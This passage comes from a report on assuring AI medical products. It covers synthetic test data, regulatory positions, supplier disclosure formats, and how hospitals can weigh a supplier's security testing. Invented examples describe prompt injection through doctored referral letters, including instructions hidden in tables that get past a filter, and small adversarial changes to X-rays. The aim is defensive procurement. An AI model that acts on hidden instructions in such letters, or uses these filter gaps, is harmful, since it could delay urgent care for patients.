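| Real cases alone | Not relevant | 88% | 84.8% to 91.2% |
| Corrected, close counterparts | 20 | 89% | 86.7% to 91.3% |
| Corrected, looser counterparts | 40 | 89% | 85.8% to 92.2% |
| Corrected, unrelated counterparts | 72 | 89% | 84.8% to 93.2% |

The correction narrows the interval by more than a quarter when the counterparts are close, but barely narrows it when they are looser. When they are unrelated, the supplier would have done better to ignore the synthetic data. Adding more synthetic cases hardly helps, since even in the best of these examples, going from 5,000 to 5 million would reduce the margin only from about 2.3 points to 2.2.

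A refined version gives the synthetic results less weight when they follow the real ones poorly. *Sim2Val* (2025) shows that with the best weight, the result is never less precise than the real cases alone. As the number of synthetic cases grows, the variance of the estimate approaches

(1 − ρ²) × σ²/*n*,

where *n* is the number of real cases, σ² is the variance of their results, and ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results. In the example with close counterparts, ρ is about 0.74, so 400 real cases become worth at most about 890. With the looser counterparts, ρ is about 0.46 and they are worth at most about 510. The supplier has to estimate the weight from its own sample, so it should be wary of using very few real cases. In simulations for *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), formulas for the necessary sample size were generally accurate, but the largest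 errors typically came with very small real samples.

The calculation also depends on how the supplier chose the cases. The procedure in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another paper on robots, draws all the test situations from one population and randomly picks which ones to test in the real world. For the X-ray product, the 400 patients must therefore be a random sample of those the product will serve, and the 5,000 synthetic cases must represent the same population. The supplier must make the counterparts with the same method and care as the 5,000 cases. It also needs correct diagnoses for the real patients, and it must not have trained the generator or the classifier on those patients' data. If the 400 come from one hospital, the corrected figure applies to that hospital.

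These conditions are easier to meet in robotics, where testers can photograph a room and rebuild it on a computer. To create an exact counterpart of a patient's X-ray, they would need a digital copy of that patient's chest. A supplier might instead generate an X-ray matched on age, sex, scanner and diagnosis, but this looser match may give a low correlation.

The correction applies to an average. If the 400 real patients include only three with portable X-rays, the supplier learns almost nothing about whether its synthetic portable X-rays are too easy. The method therefore helps least with rare cases, which are the main reason for using synthetic data.

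### What regulators say about synthetic data

| Document | Status | Position on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft guidance | A supplier should explain fully how it made the data and why they are fit for purpose |
| GMP Annex 22, clause 5.6 | Draft | Generated test data or labels are not recommended, and any use needs full justification |
| MHRA and PHG Foundation report | Expert report, not official guidance | Specific considerations apply in regulatory submissions, especially if synthetic data are a large part of the evidence |
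| Financial Conduct Authority expert group reports | Expert reports, not guidance | Firms should build synthetic data into their existing governance |

The FDA's draft sets no minimum number of real cases and lets the supplier make its own argument, but its request for reasons is demanding. For example, a supplier might use one synthetic set for two purposes, to search for failures and to estimate sensitivity. Scores for how closely the synthetic data resemble real data would not alone justify the sensitivity estimate.

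Draft Annex 22, available as *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, starts from a presumption against generated test data. Clause 5.6 gives generative AI as one example of how data might be generated, so it appears to cover simulation as well. It also covers generated labels, so a supplier that photographed 10,000 real vials and had a model decide which were cracked would have to justify using the model's labels.

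Another clause requires test data to include all common and rare variations, which is difficult if some defects almost never occur. Unlike a hospital, a drug manufacturer can produce rare cases on purpose, by cracking some vials and photographing them. The photographs would be real even though the defects were deliberate. The manufacturer should still check that the deliberate cracks look like those that occur on the production line.

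The annex defines test data as the data used to estimate the final model's performance. On that reading, a supplier may still use generated images during development to look for failures, and clause 5.6 would apply only when the supplier presents results on such images as evidence of performance. The questions that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published for its 2026 workshop on the annex are mostly about using generative models in production, and none are about generated test data.

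*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich and colleagues, 2025) sets out considerations from a working group convened by the UK's MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, which says the report builds on existing regulatory guidance. The MHRA concluded from its work with Philips that manufacturers need guidance on the quality of synthetic data and how to validate them. It now allows companies in the AI Airlock to try products on synthetic or simulated data in a virtual test environment, according to the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration*. This does not mean that the MHRA will accept the same data as proof that a product works.

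The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, set up its expert group on synthetic data in 2023. The group's first report, *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services*, included system testing and model validation among its main themes. Its second, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), covers governance. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA report using synthetic data in financial services* (2025) notes that the second report sets out good practices but does not offer guidance. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Report* (2025), it recommends keeping a clear chain of evidence throughout the life of the synthetic data. With such a record, a bank could check whether the supplier's generator learned from the same past frauds as the supplier's fraud-detection model. If it did, a high detection rate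 on synthetic fraud would be weak evidence of how the model handles a new scheme.

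## Reporting known weaknesses and relying on a supplier's tests

A hospital rarely watches a supplier's tests, so it has to judge how serious each weakness is from the wording of the supplier's written report. Suppliers often list everything unfavourable under one heading, such as "known limitations", although the entries may call for different responses. The table separates four kinds of entry, again with invented examples from the X-ray product.

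| Kind | Meaning | X-ray example | What the supplier should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A condition beyond which the evidence no longer supports the performance claim | X-rays above noise level 10 | The threshold, how to measure it, and what the product does beyond it |
| Known vulnerability | A weakness that testers or attackers have already used | The letter filter misses some instructions hidden in tables | Affected versions, what an attacker needs, a precaution for now and the date of a fix |
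| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the controls in place | About 3 in 100 doctored letters still change the summary | The attack success rate, its confidence interval, the assumed attacker and the possible harm |
| Untested condition | Something the supplier has no evidence about | Letters that arrive as scanned pictures | What the tests left out, why, and any plan to test it |

A problem can move from one kind to another. Suppose testers finally try scanned letters, and hidden instructions in them change 20 of 50 summaries. The untested condition is now a known vulnerability, and hospitals need a warning at once. The supplier then adds a step that extracts and filters the text from each scan, which cuts successful attacks to 2 in 50. It can now report what remains as a residual risk, but the language model is as easy to mislead as before, and a better attack might get past the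 new step.

Mixing up these kinds can mislead a hospital even if every statement is true. A supplier that has tested nothing can truthfully write "no known vulnerabilities". A supplier that calls a residual risk "low" is partly guessing, because it knows how often an attack works but not how often anyone will try it at a particular hospital or how long the patient will wait. It should either give the success rate and let the hospital judge the risk, or state what it assumed about the hospital.

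### Five disclosure formats

Suppliers report weaknesses in several kinds of document, which differ in what they usually leave out.

| Format | What it covers | Best use | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose, data, performance and limitations | Comparing models quickly | Attacks, and safeguards outside the model |
| System card | A model together with its safeguards and other parts | Reading test results in context | No fixed structure, so omissions are hard to notice |
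| Component inventory | The models, datasets and software inside a product | Checking whether a newly reported weakness affects the product | Test results |
| Vulnerability notice | One weakness, the affected versions and the remedy | Acting quickly | Weaknesses that nobody has reported |
| Questionnaire | The supplier's answers to a buyer's questions | Filling gaps in the other documents | Anything the buyer did not ask |

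Inventories and vulnerability notices are much more useful together. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced models with published security warnings from Hugging Face, where developers share models, into software projects that used them, and found that warnings on the site have limited effect by themselves. A hospital that bought a finished product has no reason to check Hugging Face, but if it has an inventory, it can search for the model's name when it hears of a warning.

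*Questions to ask AI suppliers*, a guide from the Australian government, advises buyers to look for evidence of testing and not just assurances. It also covers known failure points, who built the model, and whether the buyer can test updates before they take effect. None of its questions concerns attacks on the model, so a supplier could answer them all well without mentioning attacks such as doctored letters. A hospital could add, "Which attacks on the model did you try, and how often did each succeed?"

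### The CETaS system card and later practice

Powell and Oswald (2024) designed a system card for companies that supply AI to Britain's national security bodies. They wrote their paper, *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, after interviewing 28 people from government, industry and academia and holding a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

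A government interviewee said that existing model cards "only tell you so much" and do not explain how a developer protected its data against poisoning. Interviewees also complained that the cards rarely separate claims from evidence, so developers can simply write down an opinion. An industry expert said that readers of early system cards could easily find the evidence convincing but struggled to see what was missing.

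The six parts of the CETaS card cover a summary, the purpose and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and later reviews. Under security, suppliers are asked for all available evidence, such as red teaming and adversarial testing reports, compliance with standards, and data storage plans. They are also asked for details of residual security risks "where possible". That phrase could let a reluctant supplier submit a certificate and a storage plan and leave the rest blank, though a reviewer would at least see the blank space in a fixed form. Powell and Oswald describe the card as a starting point and call for more research on how suppliers can prove that an AI system is secure.

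Some later documents go further. ETSI's 2025 standard requires developers to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 give results for prompt-injection tests. But few other companies publish as much. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used AI agents. Only four had a system card of their own. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some companies may share results privately with customers, which the index would not capture.

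### What public summaries of medical devices contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most of the devices it authorises. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) describes these summaries as among the few regulatory documents that hospitals and patient advocates can routinely read. In its draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends that a summary cover the type of model, its limitations, the training and test data, the uncertainty of its predictions and any plans for updates. It tells suppliers to leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Suppliers can also include a model card, and the FDA suggests that the card cover known failure modes and cybersecurity risks.

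The draft contains a completed example for fictional software that screens electrocardiograms for a disease. Its cybersecurity entry states only that testing "was conducted" and that the manufacturer provided documentation. It doesn't name an attack or give a result, so a supplier that copied it would tell hospitals almost nothing about security. The example also shows why hospitals should read past the first table of results. A table comparing the software with an older device gives the software's sensitivity as 87%, based on data used during development, but the clinical study found 84%.

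Three studies have counted what real summaries contain. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) searches summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six aspects of trustworthy AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines every such device authorised in 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers summaries dating back to 1995.

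| Study | Summaries | Security, safety or robustness | Other disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, of which 519 went into the final analysis | 299 had evidence of robustness | 43 had evidence of traceability, such as version records or the origin of data |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 | 91 (54.2%) mentioned cybersecurity | 49 (29.2%) gave both sensitivity and specificity |
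| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 195 (28.2%) reported a safety assessment, and 29 (4.2%) listed algorithm errors as a risk | 79 (11.4%) had test data available online |

Salih and colleagues reported robustness evidence in 57.6% of the 519 summaries in their final analysis. They had already excluded the other 586 for lack of relevant evidence. If none of those covered robustness, the share of all 1,105 summaries is about 27%.

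Readers can learn little about resistance to attack even from that smaller share. Most of the robustness evidence concerned repeatability and similar properties, and the scoring criteria did not list attack tests. Almarie and colleagues counted any mention of cybersecurity, so a sentence like the one in the FDA's example would count. None of the three studies counted how many summaries gave the results of attacks on the model.

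Disclosure has not clearly improved with time. Lin and colleagues found that 28.4% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had data online, up from 1.6% of earlier ones, but that the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Salih and colleagues found no significant link between the year and how many aspects a summary covered. All these figures describe only what the public can read, and FDA reviewers may have seen detailed security tests for a device whose summary doesn't mention them.

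Documents about openly shared models have similar gaps. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card in January 2026. But *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found no substantive risk information in about 85% of the 64,116 cards it examined that had a section on risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that the cards in a sample of 100 often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth.

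In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to generate component inventories, or AI bills of materials, for 97,940 models from their Hugging Face pages. Every inventory had all the fields that the format requires, such as a serial number. But on average, 19.5% of the fields for model-card information were complete, and about 39% of the inventories named a training dataset. The software may have missed some information that was on the pages. Still, a supplier that offers "a complete AI bill of materials" could mean only that the file is in the right format.

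### What a hospital assumes when it relies on a test

Suppose the X-ray supplier reports that 3% of doctored letters still work when its filter is on. A hospital that expects roughly the same result on its own site is making five assumptions:

- The product it received is the one the supplier tested.
- The tested attacks include those the hospital faces.
- The testers tried hard enough.
- The results carry over to the hospital's own letters, equipment and staff.
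- The supplier reported its unfavourable results too.

If the five assumptions were independent and the hospital were 90% sure of each, it would be only 59% sure that all five were true, so each one needs its own evidence.

**The tested version.** A version number may not identify everything that matters. The supplier might have tested version 4.2 with the filter at its strictest setting and delivered the same version with a looser setting. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* argues that records should cover the software version, configuration, model lineage and runtime environment. The X-ray supplier can list these for both the tested and the delivered product, and give the hospital a cryptographic hash of the classifier file to check.

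Later changes can make a correct list out of date. A supplier can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to authorise specified future changes in advance, but Almarie and colleagues found such plans for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of any change to the model, the filter or their settings, and new test results when the change could affect security.

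A supplier tests the attacks it thought of, and a hospital that reads the supplier's list first may overlook the same routes the supplier missed. The hospital can instead start by listing every way that an image, a letter or an update reaches the product, then compare that list with the test report. If it finds nine routes and the report covers five, it can block some of the other four, ask the supplier to test the rest, or knowingly accept the uncertainty.

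**The strength of the tests.** A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak or that the testers gave up early. The original report should show how long they worked and whether they could adapt their attacks to the filter. Raw results, with one row per attempt, are better still. Suppose they show that all 12 successes among the 400 doctored letters came from the 40 that contained tables. The filter then failed on 30% of letters with tables and on none of the others. The 3% average would greatly understate the risk for a hospital whose clinics use a form laid out as a table.

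Products can perform poorly in a hospital's ordinary use. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The best way to address this concern is to test the product locally. In the FDA's example, each hospital either collects data for a month before using the software on all its patients or supplies past records for the same purpose.

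A hospital can also test security locally, with the supplier's consent, in an isolated copy of the product. Sixty doctored letters are too few to measure a 3% success rate precisely, but enough to show whether the filter is working at all, because about 2 attacks should succeed with it on and about 18 with it off.

A supplier can mislead buyers without altering any numbers by leaving out unfavourable test results. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 8%, and the supplier commissions four separate tests with 100 letters each. By chance, the lowest of the four measured rates will typically be about 5%, so buyers who see only that report will underestimate how often the attack succeeds.

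Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered clinical trials, and only 12 had posted results. Their search relied on trial numbers in FDA documents, so it may have missed some trials. They write that negative or inconclusive findings seldom become public. Suppliers have no comparable public register of security tests, which makes an unreported failure harder to notice. A hospital can ask for a dated list of every security test the supplier commissioned, including abandoned ones, and for a contractual promise that the list is complete.

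ETSI's standard recommends independent testers, who make weak tests and missing results less likely. Some risk remains because the supplier usually chooses the testing firm, pays it and sets the scope. The hospital can ask the firm to send its report directly, and can ask what the supplier excluded from the tests.

Several of these safeguards depend on the contract, which an interviewee told Powell and Oswald "is king". Powell and Oswald suggest clauses that include a right to audits and spot checks, by an outside party if necessary, and a duty to report and repair faults. They also suggest keeping a copy of the system as it was when harm occurred, because a later update could make the cause impossible to find. Deadlines should apply to both sides. The FDA's example encourages hospitals to report problems within 48 hours, but gives no deadline for the manufacturer to warn hospitals of a new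 weakness.

All this evidence matters most in hospitals where radiologists rarely open the original letters.

### Products built on another company's model

A supplier that rents a language model may be unable to answer some of the hospital's questions. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents depended on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, but it published neither the methods nor the results. A buyer relying on public information could therefore learn little about how either company's part of the product had performed.

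Good results for each part would not show that the whole system is secure either. According to research on AI supply chains cited by Powell and Oswald, guarantees for separate components may not hold when the components are combined, and evaluators may have assumed a different attacker for each. For example, the model's maker might have tested an attacker who types into a chat window, while the X-ray supplier tested one who sends letters. Multiplying the two success rates would not give the success rate of any real attack.

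The X-ray supplier can test the finished product without seeing inside the language model, by feeding it doctored letters and reading the summaries. An outside attacker would have to work the same way. These tests will miss a backdoor if the testers never use its trigger, and they reveal nothing about the training data or about tests that the maker ran but did not publish. The supplier should list these as untested conditions and not imply that the maker's reputation makes up for the missing tests.

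The supplier can also negotiate with the model's maker for a fixed model version, notice of changes and prompt warnings about new vulnerabilities. It also needs the right to pass those warnings on, because otherwise it might have to choose between breaking its contract with the maker and leaving its hospitals uninformed of a serious weakness. A small supplier may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It should then tell buyers which terms it failed to get, since a rival product may use a model from a more open company.

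Staufer and colleagues point out that when products depend on a few models, evaluators can concentrate on those models, but a fault in one could affect many products at once. A hospital might buy its letter summaries, discharge notes and appointment system from three suppliers that all rent the same language model. Component inventories would show the hospital that a single weakness could affect all three.

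### How much detail to disclose

Suppliers have a reasonable case for not disclosing some weaknesses. If the X-ray supplier announced that instructions hidden in tables get past its filter, anyone able to send a letter would know what to try, and fifty hospitals would be exposed until the next version arrived. Software companies often keep a flaw confidential until they have a fix, then publish both. This works less well for prompt injection, which has no complete fix, so a supplier that waited for one might never warn its buyers.

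However, buyers can protect themselves only from weaknesses they know about. A hospital that hears about the tables can tell radiologists to open those letters, which takes little effort. Secrecy may also achieve little if attackers can find the weakness anyway. Some published attacks on image classifiers need fewer than 1,000 queries, although others need many more. Suppliers may also withhold information for commercial reasons rather than for patient safety. Powell and Oswald's interviewees attributed suppliers' reluctance to share information partly to worries about trade secrets and intellectual property.

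The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard a weakness is to find without help, which will vary from case to case. Suppliers can settle much of it by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The hospital needs to know that tables are a problem, which versions are affected and what to do, but it doesn't need the twelve letters that worked.

| Recipient | What it should receive | What the supplier can hold back |
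|---|---|---|
| Public | Kinds of attack tested, main results and limits, whether the testers were independent, and the number of unresolved vulnerabilities | Details that would help someone exploit an unfixed weakness |
| Buyer, under a confidentiality agreement | Exact versions, threat models, full counts, known vulnerabilities with precautions, untested conditions and original outside reports | Working examples of attacks, unless the buyer can test them safely |
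| Regulator | All of the above, plus raw results and working examples | Nothing relevant to safety |

A hospital needs the buyer's version before it signs, while it can still choose another product. The supplier should also assume that some of this information will leak, because if five people at each of fifty hospitals read that version, 250 people will know about the tables.

Suppliers can use tiered disclosure as an excuse to say very little in public. Publishing the number of unresolved vulnerabilities makes this harder, because a reader who sees "one unresolved weakness, details available to customers" at least knows what to ask for. Many hospitals have nobody who can interpret a red-team report, and Powell and Oswald's interviewees described a similar shortage of skills in government. A one-page disclosure in plain language, backed by the full reports, would help both hospitals and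 government buyers.

### A one-page disclosure for the X-ray product

The page below is the buyer's version, and all its details are invented. The last column shows what the supplier would also publish.

| Item | Supplier's entry | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Product and versions | Classifier 4.2, letter filter 2.1 and a rented language model fixed at its June 2026 version. We tested and delivered the same versions and settings. | Same, without the language model's name |
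| Use | Orders the reading queue and summarises referral letters. A radiologist must still read every image. | Same |
| Altered X-rays | The attacker has one clinic's upload account and changes brightness by up to 2 levels out of 255. Attacks succeeded on 120 of 300 images without blurring and 9 of 300 with it (3%, 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.6%). | Results only |
| Cost of blurring | Sensitivity falls from 94% to 92%, so we blur only images from outside clinics. | Same |
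| Doctored letters | The attacker can send letters but has no access to the product. Attacks succeeded with 120 of 400 letters without the filter and 12 of 400 with it (3%, 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.2%). | Results only |
| Known vulnerability | The filter missed hidden instructions in 12 of 40 letters that contained tables. Open the original of any such letter until version 2.2, which all customers will receive free in March 2027. | "One unresolved weakness in the letter filter" |
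| Limit | Without blurring, our evidence supports a sensitivity of at least 85% up to noise level 10. Above that level the product gives no score and moves the image to the top of the queue. | Same |
| Residual risk | About 3 in 100 attacks like those we tested would still succeed. An altered image or a missing symptom could delay urgent care. We do not know how often anyone will attack your hospital. | Same |
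| Not tested | Scanned letters, instructions in plain sight, cropped images, noise combined with blurring, and attackers who have the classifier's parameters. | "List available to customers" |
| Rented language model | We have not seen its maker's internal test reports and cannot check its training data for poisoning. We tested the finished product ourselves. | Same |
| Testers and earlier results | Two testers from an outside firm worked for six weeks in autumn 2026. We paid them and agreed the scope. An earlier filter, version 2.0, failed its test in May 2026, when 52 of 400 attacks succeeded. Both original reports are available. | Dates, independence and both results |
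| Changes and incidents | We give 30 days' notice of planned changes and warn you within 72 hours of confirming a new vulnerability or attack. We keep a copy of every released version for five years. | Same |
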